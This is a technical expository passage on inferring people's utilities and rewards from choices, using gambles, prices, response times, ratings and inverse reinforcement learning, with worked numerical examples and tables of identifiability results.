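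A model can predict choices accurately even if its parameter estimates are inaccurate, so Zhu and colleagues measured the errors in both. They simulated 1,000 runs of 200 rounds for each of several bandits. With two arms, a Bayesian method had the smallest errors on both measures, and the faster methods came close.

Good recovery results can be misleading. If researchers give every simulated person an inverse temperature of 3 and also fix it at 3 in the fit, they will recover sensitivity well. Suppose real participants all have a sensitivity of 2, but some have an inverse temperature of 1.5. The same fit would give those participants a sensitivity of 1. To detect this error, researchers have to let the inverse temperature vary in the simulation while keeping it fixed in the fit.

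The simulated people are also built to follow the fitted model, while real people may get bored, repeat choices out of habit or change strategy. Williams and colleagues report that in an earlier study, Schaaf and colleagues could identify the parameters well from simulated choices but not from human ones. In that study, participants' mood was related to their estimated sensitivity to negative feedback. Recovery shows that a method would work if the model were true, but researchers need other tests to find out whether the model describes people.

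### Absolute and context-relative values

The standard model assumes that a reward of a given size has the same effect wherever it occurs. People might instead judge it against the other rewards available at the time. Suppose someone learns about two separate pairs of options. In the first pair, one option pays 10 points with a probability of 75%, and the other pays 10 points with a probability of 25%. The second pair has the same probabilities but pays 1 point.

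| Option | Average reward | Reward divided by the pair's range | Reward minus the pair's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, 75% | 7.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 10 points, 25% | 2.5 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 1 point, 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 point, 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

If people store absolute values and have an inverse temperature of 1, those who have learned the odds should pick the better option 99% of the time in the first pair and 62% in the second. If they divide by the range, they should do equally well in both. But equal performance would not show that people divide by the range, because choices within a pair again reveal only the product of the inverse temperature and the difference in stored values. People might store absolute values and choose with a higher inverse temperature when the stakes are low.

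A choice between options from different pairs is more informative. Someone who stores absolute values should prefer the worse 10-point option, worth 2.5 points on average, to the better 1-point option, worth 0.75, while someone who stores either kind of relative value should prefer the 1-point option. In experiments of this type, Stefano Palminteri, Sophie Bavard and colleagues found that people often choose the 1-point option, even though its average reward is less than a third as large.

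This is good evidence against purely absolute values, but it does not show how people adjust for context. Offering a choice between the two better options would help, because people who divide by the range should be indifferent, while people who subtract the average should prefer the 10-point option. People may also combine absolute and relative values.

An observer who saw only these later choices would wrongly conclude that the 1-point option paid more.

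### Eye movements as evidence of beliefs

The standard model also assumes a particular learning rule. *Nonparametric learning rules from bandit experiments* (Hu, Kayaba and Shum, 2013) avoids this assumption by recording where participants looked. Suppose someone loses on a green slot machine and then plays it again. They may still think green is the better machine, or they may now favour the blue one and have chosen green through random error. If they looked mostly at the blue machine before choosing, the second explanation becomes more likely.

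Kayaba (2013), in *Essays on Learning and Econometrics*, describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-one participants each played 200 rounds. The good machine paid 50 cents with a probability of 70% and the bad one with a probability of 40%. Otherwise, participants lost 50 cents. After each round, the good and bad machines swapped with a probability of 15%. An eye tracker measured how much longer participants looked at the blue machine than at the green one, as a share of the time they took to choose.

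The researchers treated this measure as a noisy indicator of belief. They assumed that choices depend only on the person's current belief, but did not assume a formula for how beliefs change or lead to choices. The estimated beliefs rose more readily after a win than they fell after a loss.

If an ideal Bayesian learner starts with a 50% belief that green is good, a win on green raises that belief to about 60%, after allowing for a possible swap, and a loss lowers it to about 38%. The learner should therefore switch after the loss. As a group, participants repeated their choice about 87% of the time after a win and about half the time after a loss. Individuals differed widely, and one participant stayed with green after 89% of losses on it.

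The estimated learning rules would earn about $4 less than the Bayesian one at the median, about a quarter of typical winnings. They would earn about as much as the standard value-update model or a habit of repeating winning choices. Earnings are a weak test of how people learn in this task, because random choices win 55% of rounds and the best strategy wins only about 58%.

The conclusions about beliefs depend on gaze reflecting belief. Kayaba cites research in which people choosing the more attractive of two faces looked increasingly at the one they went on to choose. This tendency was much weaker when they had to choose the less attractive face, which suggests that gaze reflects preference and not just the coming choice. In the slot-machine task, however, people might also look at a machine because its colour stands out or because they are unsure about it. Asking participants what they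 believed would be a more direct check, but in pilot sessions this made the experiment too long.

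## Data that fix the size of differences

Eye tracking helped Hu and colleagues learn about beliefs that they could not infer from choices alone. Choices alone also don't determine how strongly an informed chooser prefers one option to another. The logit model gives the differences in reward only in units of her unknown noise scale, and a different noise distribution would also change the ratio between those differences. To measure the differences better, an observer can offer her new kinds of choices or record more than which option she takes.

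### Gambles

Suppose the observer offers a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The observer raises p until she takes the gamble half the time. If this happens at p = 0.6, then

utility of B = 0.6 × utility of A + 0.4 × utility of C

On a scale with C at 0 and A at 1, B is at 0.6. The means in the three-arm example give the same figure, since (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6. C is therefore 2.5 times as far below A as B is. The calculation uses only the point where the choice frequency crosses 50%, so the observer didn't need a curve that turns choice frequencies into utility differences.

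The equation assumes expected utility: she values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves this way. The most disputed condition is independence. If she is indifferent between two options, she should stay indifferent when each is replaced, with the same probability, by the same third outcome.

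If every arm pays either 0 or 1, the gamble in the example pays 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as B. Anyone who cares only about the chance of a payout is then indifferent between the two, whatever their attitude to risk. When the options are amounts of money, the probability that makes someone indifferent also depends on their attitude to risk. Someone whose utility is the square root of the amount would be indifferent between a sure €60 and a gamble on €80 or €30 when the chance of €80 is about 65%. Choices between gambles therefore measure utilities, which need not be proportional to money.

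People often violate independence, which implies that if B for certain is as good as a 60% chance of A (otherwise C), then a 50% chance of B (otherwise C) is as good as a 30% chance of A (otherwise C). In the "common ratio effect", people lean towards the safer option when it is certain but towards the riskier one when both chances are scaled down. Someone might be indifferent at a 60% chance of A when B is certain, but at 25% when B has a 50% chance, which would put B at 0.5 instead of 0.6. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues conclude from new experiments in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* that noise cannot explain the effect, so averaging over more choices would not remove it.

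Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) point out that earlier research found notably fewer violations when all the options were uncertain, so the scaled-down comparison may be safer. An observer who can ask both questions should do so, because a large difference between the answers indicates that expected utility is a poor model of this person.

Noise also limits the method. The observer treats a 50% frequency as indifference, which is correct only if the noise favours neither option. Finding the indifference point also takes many choices. With a noise scale of 0.28, raising p by 0.1 increases the utility of the gamble by only 0.05 and changes the log odds by 0.18. After 100 choices near the indifference point, the standard error of B's position is about 0.11.

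Measured risk attitudes have predicted new choices poorly. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani cite a 2023 study in which several established methods predicted choices no better than assuming that people pick the gamble with the highest average payout.

### Why ordinal data never supply a unit

Choices between gambles can show where B lies between A and C, but not how large the gap between A and C is. Doubling every utility doubles the expected utility of every gamble, so every choice stays the same. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, proves a similar result for a person who ranks sources of information instead of options.

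Suppose a person is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. An observer doesn't see her decision but learns which weather forecasts she would rather have. A forecast is useless to her if it never changes what she does, so her rankings of forecasts reveal the chance of rain at which she starts to carry the umbrella. If that chance is 30%, getting wet must be 7/3 times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella on a dry day. The rankings fix only this ratio, so the two losses could be 7 and 3, or 70 and 30.

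Whitmeyer proves that a finite number of such rankings is enough to find every action the person would ever take and the beliefs for which each is best. No number of rankings can fix the scale, but adding a finite number of utility differences does. In the example, one difference is enough. If the chance of rain is 30% and a perfect forecast is worth 2.1 units more to her than no forecast, the costs must be 7 and 3, because her expected cost without a forecast is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1.

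Even then, the observer cannot find out how much she dislikes rain when she has her umbrella, because she can do nothing about the rain and her dislike of it never affects her choices. Whitmeyer takes the utility differences as given. In practice, someone has to measure them, usually in money.

### Prices and options of known value

To measure the gap between A and B in money, the observer can charge for A and raise the price until the chooser takes A as often as B. If that price is 0.2, she values A at 0.2 more than B. As with gambles, the noise must favour neither option, but it need not follow a particular distribution.

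An observer who does assume the logit model can use that one price to convert all the other frequencies into money. If the chooser took A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time before the price was added, the log odds of A against B were 0.69, which correspond to 0.2 in money. The noise scale is 0.2 / 0.69 = 0.29, so the log odds of 1.79 between A and C correspond to 0.52. The observer can check this figure by raising the price of A until the chooser is indifferent between A and C. If that happened at 0.7, either the logit curve would be wrong or the noise would differ between the two comparisons.

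To learn how willingness to pay is distributed across a group of people, an observer needs to see sales at different prices. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) model the value of a purchase as the buyer's willingness to pay minus the price, so sales at one price identify a single point of that distribution. If 40% of people buy at €10, the observer learns that 40% value the product at more than €10, but some might value it at €10.10 and others at €100. Sales at other prices would reveal the rest of the distribution.

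Charging for A does not reveal its level. If A, B and C were all worth 0.1 more to her, the price that makes A and B equally attractive would still be 0.2. To find levels, the observer has to offer something whose value is known, such as a sure payment, instead of an arm. If she is indifferent between A and a sure 0.8, then A is worth 0.8 to her in money, on a scale where no payment is worth zero.

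One known option is not enough if the observer has only choice frequencies and does not know the noise scale. Suppose the chooser prefers A to a sure 0.5 with log odds of 1.07. A must be worth more than 0.5, but how much more depends on the scale. If the chooser also prefers A to a sure 0.7 with log odds of 0.36, then raising the sure amount by 0.2 lowers the log odds by 0.71. The noise scale is therefore 0.2 / 0.71 = 0.28, and A is worth 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.28 = 0.8.

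The same applies to a UCB learner whose bonus multiplier is unknown. One known mean sets the overall level of the means, and a second can determine the multiplier. If the observer knows that the mean rewards of A and B are 0.8 and 0.6, the counts of 9,628, 310 and 62 fit only a multiplier of 1, which implies a mean of 0.3 for C.

Prices can measure how much more a person values one option than another only if a small amount of money is worth about the same to that person throughout the range, and if adding a price changes nothing else about the choice. A higher price may make a product seem better, and a buyer may run out of money, as Zillow's advertisers did. Equal willingness to pay also does not show that two people would benefit equally, because €10 may be trivial for one person and a day's food for another.

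Asking people for a price is quicker than finding it through repeated choices, but they have little reason to answer carefully if nothing depends on their answer. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* describes food experiments in which participants first state the most they would pay, then choose between pairs of snacks. They state their prices in an "incentive-compatible" auction, where an honest answer is in their own interest.

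### Response times and the drift-diffusion model

People usually take longer over close decisions. A choice that takes ten seconds and one that takes half a second count the same in a choice frequency, although the faster one probably reflects a clearer preference.

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists and neuroscientists often use, describes a choice as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The evidence starts at 0 and drifts towards the better option at a rate v, while random noise pushes it both ways. The person takes A when the evidence reaches a, and B when it reaches −a. A large a means that she is cautious and waits for strong evidence. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second,

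P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The first formula is the logit curve again, with log odds of 2av. Choice frequencies therefore reveal only the product of caution and drift. The mean time separates them, since combining the two formulas gives

v = √( log odds × (P − 0.5) / mean time )

Suppose she chooses A over B 73% of the time. If her choices take one second on average, the drift is about 0.48 and a is 1.04. If they take two seconds, the drift is 0.34 and a is 1.47. In the second case the evidence is weaker, but she waits for more of it, so she still chooses A 73% of the time.

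This matters when caution differs between comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time in one second, and B beats C 73% of the time in two seconds, the choice frequencies suggest that the gaps are equal, but the drifts suggest that the first is 1.4 times as large as the second.

If her caution stays the same, times are most useful for very unequal options. The table shows the model's predictions for a = 1.04.

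| Frequency of choosing A | Drift | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.08 seconds |
| 73% | 0.48 | 1.00 seconds |
| 88% | 0.96 | 0.82 seconds |
| 99% | 2.21 | 0.46 seconds |
| 99.9% | 3.32 | 0.31 seconds |

An observer can barely tell 99% from 99.9% by counting 100 choices. But the mean times differ by 0.15 seconds, and with 100 choices their standard errors would be only about 0.03 and 0.02 seconds.

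The drift is not yet a utility difference. The observer has to assume how the two are related, usually by a constant:

drift = k × (utility of A − utility of B)

A drift of 0.48 corresponds to a utility difference of 0.2 if k is 2.4, and 0.4 if k is 1.2. If k is the same for every pair, the ratio of two drifts equals the ratio of the utility differences. If she finds some differences harder to notice than others, k varies and the ratios can be wrong. The drift's value also depends on the assumed noise of 1, because doubling the noise's standard deviation, the drift and a would leave both choices and times unchanged.

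Recorded response times also include the time it takes to read the options and press a key. If this takes 0.3 seconds of a one-second response, the true drift is 0.57 instead of 0.48. Researchers can estimate this delay from the whole distribution of response times, but the estimate relies more heavily on the model.

Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times and a model of the decision*, tested whether fitting choices and response times together predicts new choices better than the usual logistic model. Fitting both can also help with learning models. If a group of patients chooses less consistently than a comparison group, response times can show whether the patients are less cautious. But if the patients have a lower drift rate, the observer still cannot tell whether they care less about the rewards or have more trouble seeing which option is better.

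### Response times without a noise law

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, also use response times but assume much less. They model the momentary utility difference between two options as its true value plus noise that averages zero. They assume that a larger momentary difference, in either direction, leads to a faster choice, but they do not assume how much faster.

Suppose A wins 73 times out of 100. Without assumptions about the noise, B could still be better. A might win by 1 on those 73 occasions, and B by 5 on the other 27, for an average difference of 0.62 in favour of B. In that case the choices of B should be fast, because B wins by a wide margin. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A is at least as good as B if, at every time t,

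number of A choices made within t ≥ number of B choices made within t

A faster choice means a wider margin, so the condition implies that A wins by more than any given margin at least as often as B does. The average difference therefore cannot favour B. If 20 of the 27 choices of B took less than a second, but only 15 of the choices of A did, the condition would fail and we could not tell from the data which option is better.

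This result gives only a ranking. If the noise is also symmetric, response times can show which of two utility differences is larger. Suppose A beats C in 88% of choices. The momentary difference in utility exceeds its average in half of all choices. A wins all of these, and they are its fastest wins because they have the widest margins. They make up 50/88, or 57%, of A's wins. So the time by which 57% of A's wins have occurred is the response time for a choice in which the momentary difference was exactly average.

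If B beats C 73% of the time, the corresponding share is 50/73, or 68%. If A's time is shorter than B's, A is further above C than B is, so A is better than B even though nobody has offered her a choice between them. Comparing average or median times would be unreliable, because the right percentile depends on how often each option wins.

Response times measure these differences only if the observer knows how the differences affect speed. If the time in seconds equals one divided by the difference, times of one and two seconds mean differences of 1 and 0.5. If it equals one divided by the square of the difference, the same times mean differences of 1 and 0.71. Benkert and colleagues prove that an observer who knew this relationship could recover the whole distribution of momentary differences. An observer who knows only that larger differences lead to faster choices can learn only the properties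 of the distribution that stay the same whichever such relationship holds.

Response times can also correct for defaults, whose effects we cannot distinguish from preferences by observing choices alone. In one application, Benkert and colleagues consider two presentations of a choice, each pushing people towards a different option. They assume that both push an indifferent person equally hard, so she takes the favoured option equally quickly in both. Suppose that within two seconds, 60% of people choose A in the version that favours A, and 40% choose B in the version that favours B. These shares sum to 100%, so an indifferent person takes two seconds, and 60% of people truly prefer A. The researchers found their predictions very accurate when they compared them with choices made under a neutral presentation.

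There is good evidence that people take longer over close decisions, including outside the laboratory. For example, Benkert and colleagues cite research showing that journal editors take longer over a paper when its quality makes the decision close. But many other things affect response times, such as how fast someone reads, how long the question is, and how high the stakes are.

### How well the time-based predictions work

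In the 2021 version of their paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer applied the percentile method to choices between snacks, using Clithero's data. It correctly predicted 80.7% of choices for pairs they had left out. To predict exact choice frequencies, they also assumed that the noise has the same distribution for every pair. Their average error was 23.7 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for Clithero's drift-diffusion model.

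Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested the method on two experiments with gambles. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the second, 30 people made 200 choices each. They used only comparisons with one reference gamble to predict choices between the others. They compared the method with four standard models that each describe a person's attitude to risk with a particular curve.

| Measure | Experiment | Time-based method | Standard models |
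|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly | First | 76% | 55–60% |
| Choices predicted correctly | Second | 72% | 51–59% |
| Average error in choice frequencies, in percentage points | First | 21 | 14–38 |
| Average error in choice frequencies, in percentage points | Second | 26 | 19–40 |

The time-based method was clearly better at predicting which option people would choose, but not how often they would choose it. In each experiment, at least one standard model predicted these frequencies with less error, though not the same model both times.

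The advantage in the first two rows may not come entirely from response times. The standard models must use one curve to describe a person's attitude to all the gambles, while the time-based method can rank each gamble separately. Ranking the gambles by how often the person chooses each one over the reference would also avoid the curve, and comparing that ranking with the time-based one would show how much the response times add.

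### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to learn utilities from many people and many options. It treats a faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one person, so that a slow reader's strong preferences do not look weaker than a fast reader's mild ones.

Suppose one person chooses A over C in 1.2 seconds, B over C in 1.7 and A over B in 2.3. The method proceeds as follows:

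1. Write each comparison with the preferred option first, and sort the comparisons from fastest to slowest.
2. Add an artificial item with a strength of 0 to the end of the list.
3. Treat the strength of each comparison as the utility of the preferred option minus that of the other.
4. Find the utilities that make the order of the list most probable.

For the last step, Kaufmann and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which applies Luce's rule repeatedly. The probability that a comparison comes first is exp(its strength) divided by the sum of exp(strength) over the whole list. One then removes the first comparison and repeats the calculation for the next place. The artificial item keeps the strengths positive because every comparison must rank above it. If the list contains only one comparison besides the artificial item, the formula reduces to the logit model, so choices without recorded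 times can go into the same fit.

The order of the three times shows that B is further above C than it is below A. On a scale with C at 0 and A at 1, B could therefore be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. With many options, such comparisons restrict the utilities much more, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that under reasonable assumptions the comparisons identify the utilities up to a shift and a scale. In a small dataset, the exact position of B would depend partly on the Plackett–Luce formula.

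Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether the method had learned the sizes of differences as well as their order. For pairs of options, they calculated the correlation between the true and estimated absolute differences in utility. A correlation of 1 means that the relative sizes are exactly right, and 0 means that the method has learned nothing about them. Doubling all the estimated utilities leaves the correlation unchanged, so the correlation does not test the unit of utility.

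ResponseRank was tested on simulated choices and response times, generated from known utilities with a logit model and with a drift-diffusion model. About 8% of the choices were errors, and the simulated people responded at different speeds. ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as a standard logit fit to perform as well. This advantage came from the response times, since shuffling them removed it.

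They also report better results in a language task and in simulated control tasks, but neither used response times as the signal of strength. The language task used how far the people judging the answers agreed with one another, which can be a poor guide to strength when a minority cares much more than the majority. The control tasks used simulated scores. These experiments show that the method can use a noisy signal of strength, but not how well people's actual response times would work as one.

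### Direct ratings

The observer can also ask her how much she likes each option. If she rates A, B and C at 9, 7 and 4 out of 10, B is 2 points below A and C is 5 points below A, so C is again 2.5 times as far below A as B is. One set of ratings can give these gaps even if she never chooses C over A, in which case her choice frequencies give no finite estimate of the gap between A and C.

This reading assumes that each step on the scale represents the same difference in utility. She might instead be reluctant to give very high ratings, so that moving from 7 to 9 takes a much larger improvement than moving from 4 to 6. A gamble can test this. If the steps are equal and expected utility holds, she should be indifferent between B for certain and a 60% chance of A with C otherwise. If she isn't, at least one of the two assumptions is wrong.

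Another person might rate the same options at 6, 5 and 3.5. The ratio of gaps is still 2.5, but every gap is half as large. She may care half as much, or she may use less of the scale. Researchers sometimes adjust for differences in scale use by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the spread of her ratings. This assumes that everyone's feelings vary equally, so it cannot show who cares more.

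Research on happiness has the same difficulty. Reported happiness rises less and less with income. This could mean that an extra euro adds less happiness for the rich, or that people need a larger improvement in happiness to move from 8 to 9 than from 4 to 5. Benkert and colleagues used response times to test the first explanation. They could not reject it, but they clearly rejected the opposite claim that an extra euro adds more happiness at higher incomes. This conclusion requires an assumption about how happiness affects response speed, which may also differ between rich and poor respondents.

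*Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) also uses response times in surveys to rank how strongly different groups prefer something. But if one group generally answers more slowly, the comparison has to account for that, just as a comparison of ratings has to account for groups using the scale differently.

### Observing the same person in different environments

In the cases so far, a choice affects only the reward that follows it. In many settings it also affects what happens later, so the observer has to work out whether the person likes an action itself or what it leads to.

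Suppose she decides each day whether to study or play, and studying brings some advantage the next day. She discounts that advantage by a factor of 0.9. If she studies 73% of the time and the noise scale is 1, the log odds are about 1, so

immediate advantage of studying + 0.9 × next day's advantage = 1

She might enjoy studying, with an immediate advantage of 1 and none the next day. Or she might dislike it, with an immediate disadvantage of 1 and a later advantage of 2.2. We could not tell which is right by observing more days of the same kind.

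Now suppose the observer can also watch her when the discount factor is 0.5, and she studies 65% of the time, which gives log odds of 0.6. The second equation is

immediate advantage of studying + 0.5 × next day's advantage = 0.6

The only solution is an immediate advantage of 0.1 and a later advantage of 1. The observer could create the second environment by raising the chance that the task ends before the next day, because this lowers the expected value of later rewards just as heavier discounting would.

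Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version. They consider a person who moves between a finite number of states and chooses by a logit rule, with log odds based on present and future rewards together. For any function v that assigns a value to each state, her behaviour fits the rewards

reward of action *a* in state *s* = λ log P(*a* in *s*) + v(*s*) − γ × E[v(next state)]

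where λ is the noise scale and γ the discount factor. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The choice frequencies supply only 30 independent numbers, because the frequencies in each state add up to 1. The other 10 numbers are the values of the states, and the observer can set them freely.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing choices under two different discount factors, with the same rewards, can remove this freedom except for a single constant added to all rewards. Observing choices in two environments where actions lead to different states can do the same, if the environments are different enough. They also point out that a common approach to inverse reinforcement learning amounts to assuming that the person ignores the future. In the example, this approach would attribute the whole log odds of 1 to the immediate pleasure of studying.

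A bandit with an informed chooser has only one state, so the next state is always the same as the present one. The formula becomes

reward of arm *a* = λ log P(*a*) + (1 − γ) × v

The last term is the same for every arm, so the gaps are already identified if λ is known. Every arm leads back to the same state, so a new discount factor changes only that last term, and watching her in the same bandit under another discount factor adds nothing. A learner differs in that each pull changes its beliefs, and a learner that plans ahead takes this into account. But the observer cannot apply the theorem directly to those beliefs, because they depend on rewards that only the learner sees.

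Observing her in different environments does not fix the unit either. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ, and doubling λ and all the rewards would leave her behaviour the same in every environment. The method also works only if her rewards stay the same when the environment changes and she understands the change. If she kept studying out of habit after the chance of a later reward had fallen, the observer would wrongly conclude that she enjoys studying.

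The table lists what each kind of data can add to choice frequencies.

| Added data | What they can settle | What they assume | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles between options | Ratios of gaps, without a particular noise law | Expected utility, and noise that favours neither side | People treat certainty differently or misjudge probabilities |
| Prices | Gaps in money | A constant value of money over the range, and no other effect of the price | Budgets, prices taken as signs of quality, and differences in wealth |
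| Sure payments or arms of known value | Levels, and also the unit if at least two different values are known | The observer knows what these options are worth to the chooser | Errors in the known values carry over to all the others |
| Response times with a drift-diffusion model | Whether caution or drift explains a frequency, and ratios of gaps | Drift proportional to the utility difference, with the same constant for every pair | Reading time, and differences that are harder to notice in some pairs |
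| Response times without a noise law | Which option is better and, with symmetric noise, which gap is larger | Larger momentary differences lead to faster choices | Speed depends on the person, the question or the stakes |
| Ratings of strength | Ratios of gaps for one person | Equal steps on the scale | People use scales differently |
| Different discount factors or dynamics | Immediate rewards as opposed to later ones, up to a constant | A known noise scale and unchanged rewards | Habit or misunderstanding, and no new information in a bandit with an informed chooser |

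## Checking whether a decision survives what is still unknown

Even with prices or response times, an observer rarely learns every reward exactly. Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to decide. To check, the observer can list the changes to the inferred rewards that would leave them fitting the data equally well, apply each one, and work out the decision again. If the decision never changes, the remaining uncertainty doesn't matter for that decision.

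The table runs this test on the three-arm example.

| Decision | Change to the rewards | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one arm | Lower B to 0.4 | A | A |
| B, or an even gamble between A and C | Lower B to 0.4 | B (0.6 against 0.55) | Gamble (0.55 against 0.4) |
| B, or an even gamble between A and C | Halve every reward | B (0.6 against 0.55) | B (0.3 against 0.275) |
| Pay 0.1 to exchange B for A | Add 0.1 to every reward | Pay (gap of 0.2) | Pay (gap of 0.2) |
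| Pay 0.1 to exchange B for A | Divide every reward by 4 | Pay (gap of 0.2) | Don't pay (gap of 0.05) |

An observer who knows only the ranking can't rule out the drop in B, which would reverse the choice between B and the gamble. An observer who also knows the ratios of the gaps between rewards can make that choice, but still can't decide about the fee, because dividing every reward by 4 can change that decision without changing the ratios.

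A rough estimate is sometimes enough to settle a decision. If the observer is watching a UCB learner whose bonus has an unknown multiplier m, B's gap is 0.2 × m, so the fee is worth paying whenever m is above 0.5. The even gamble between A and C is worse than B whenever B's value is more than halfway from C's to A's. For an informed chooser, this holds if the chooser picks B over C more often than A over B, whatever the noise law, as long as the same law applies to all pairs.

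For other gambles, the better choice depends on the noise law. Suppose A beats B 67% of the time and beats C 86% of the time. The logit model puts B's value 61% of the way from C to A, and the probit model puts it at 59.3%. If a gamble gives a 60% chance of A and otherwise gives C, B is better under the logit model and the gamble is better under the probit model. But the wrong choice loses at most 1% of the difference in value between A and C.

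The decision also needs to be checked against sampling error. From UCB counts of 9,628, 310 and 62, the estimated gaps are 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C, with standard errors of up to 0.028 and 0.064. C's gap exceeds twice B's by 0.1, but that difference has a standard error of up to 0.085. In roughly one run in eight, the estimates would wrongly favour the even gamble, even if the observer knew the learner's rule exactly.

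An observer who adds up values across people also has to consider multiplying each person's values by a different number, that person's noise scale. If one person prefers A to B with log odds of 1, and another prefers B to A with log odds of 2, then B has the higher total value when their noise scales are equal, but A does when the first person's noise scale is more than twice the second's. If both people preferred A, A would have the higher total whatever their noise scales.

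### Which ambiguities are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024) develop this kind of test into a general theory in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the data and the decision as outputs computed from a reward function. Ambiguity in the data is harmless for a decision if any two reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same decision.

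Processing the data therefore cannot remove a harmful ambiguity. If the action sequence leaves a decision open, the pull counts leave it open too, because they can be computed from the sequence.

Most of their theorems concern an agent that moves between states and follows a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A bandit with an informed chooser is the special case with one state. A policy there is a gamble over the arms, so ranking all policies means ranking all gambles.

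Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can turn the first into the second by combining three changes:

- Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.
- "Potential shaping", which assigns a number to each state, then adds the discounted number of the next state to each reward and subtracts the number of the current state.
- Moving reward between the possible next states without changing the average reward of any action.

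With one state, potential shaping only adds a constant, and the third change has no effect. An observer therefore needs exactly the ratios of the gaps to rank every gamble over the arms.

If the agent chooses by the logit rule and the observer knows the noise scale, only the second and third changes remain possible, so the observer can rank all policies in the environment where the agent made its choices. An agent that always takes the best action reveals much less. With two arms, the observer can still rank every gamble, because the better gamble is the one with the higher chance of the better arm. With three arms, an observer who sees the agent always take A generally can't tell whether B is better than a gamble on A and C.

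The theory also covers observers who assume the wrong model of behaviour. The logit model identifies the best arm for any informed chooser who takes every arm sometimes and the best arm most often. It ranks all gambles correctly only if nothing but the noise scale is wrong. If a chooser's noise is actually normal, a logit fit with three arms will therefore rank some gambles wrongly for some rewards, much as it did with the 60% gamble. A wrong noise scale does not affect the ranking because ranking gambles does not require a unit, but it could still lead to the wrong decision about a fee.

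### How large the errors can be

This standard counts a tiny mistake in the ranking of gambles as a failure, just like a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate therefore also define a distance between reward functions. In a one-state bandit, one can calculate it as follows:

1. Subtract the average reward from each arm's reward.
2. Divide the results by the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the ordinary distance between the two lists.

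A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all gambles the same way, and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. The researchers prove that, up to constants, the distance sets an upper and a lower limit on the worst loss from acting on the wrong rewards.

The table compares several inferred rewards with the true ones. The last column gives the largest average loss from any choice between two gambles, as a share of the gap between A and C.

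| Inferred rewards of A, B, C | Distance from 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.64, 0.36, 0.09 | 0.06 | 11% |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.22 | 40% |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 1 | 100% |

In the third row, the observer thinks B is only 20% of the way from C to A, so they would give up B for a gamble with a 21% chance of A, although B is really worth as much as a 60% chance.

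*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses this distance to show that very small errors in the assumed behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. One of its results applies to bandits where choice probabilities vary continuously with the rewards, as they do under the logit rule. However small the error in those probabilities, the error in the reward can still be large.

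For example, rewards of 0.601, 0.6 and 0.599 are at the maximum distance from rewards of 0.599, 0.6 and 0.601, but with a noise scale of 0.28, no choice probability differs between the two cases by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Mistaking one case for the other is a large error only by a measure that ignores scale, since the best and worst arms differ by just 0.002. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely. The rewards in this example are well above zero and only the gaps between them are small, so an observer would have to rule out tiny gaps to avoid the problem.

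Very large gaps are also a problem, because it is hard to infer values from frequencies near 0% or 100%. For moderate frequencies, the logit model's estimates are fairly stable. If the frequencies change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 61%, 30% and 9%, B's estimated value moves only from 61% to 63% of the way from C's to A's, and the distance is about 0.01.

The other results need an environment in which actions affect later states. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, and so can a slightly wrong model of how actions lead to new states. Consider again the person who studies or plays. Her log odds of studying are 1, and she discounts the next day's advantage by a factor of 0.9. If the observer assumes 0.89, an immediate advantage of 179 and a next-day disadvantage of 200 would fit her choices, because

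179 − 0.89 × 200 = 1

With the true discount factor, the same rewards give 179 − 0.9 × 200 = −1, so she should prefer to play. The inferred rewards therefore imply the opposite of her preference.

This worst case depends on huge rewards that almost cancel out. If the observer knew that neither advantage could exceed 2 in size, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the total by at most 0.02. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards for this reason, but warn that the true reward must remain among them. None of this affects an informed chooser in a one-state bandit.

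### Predicting how someone else will respond

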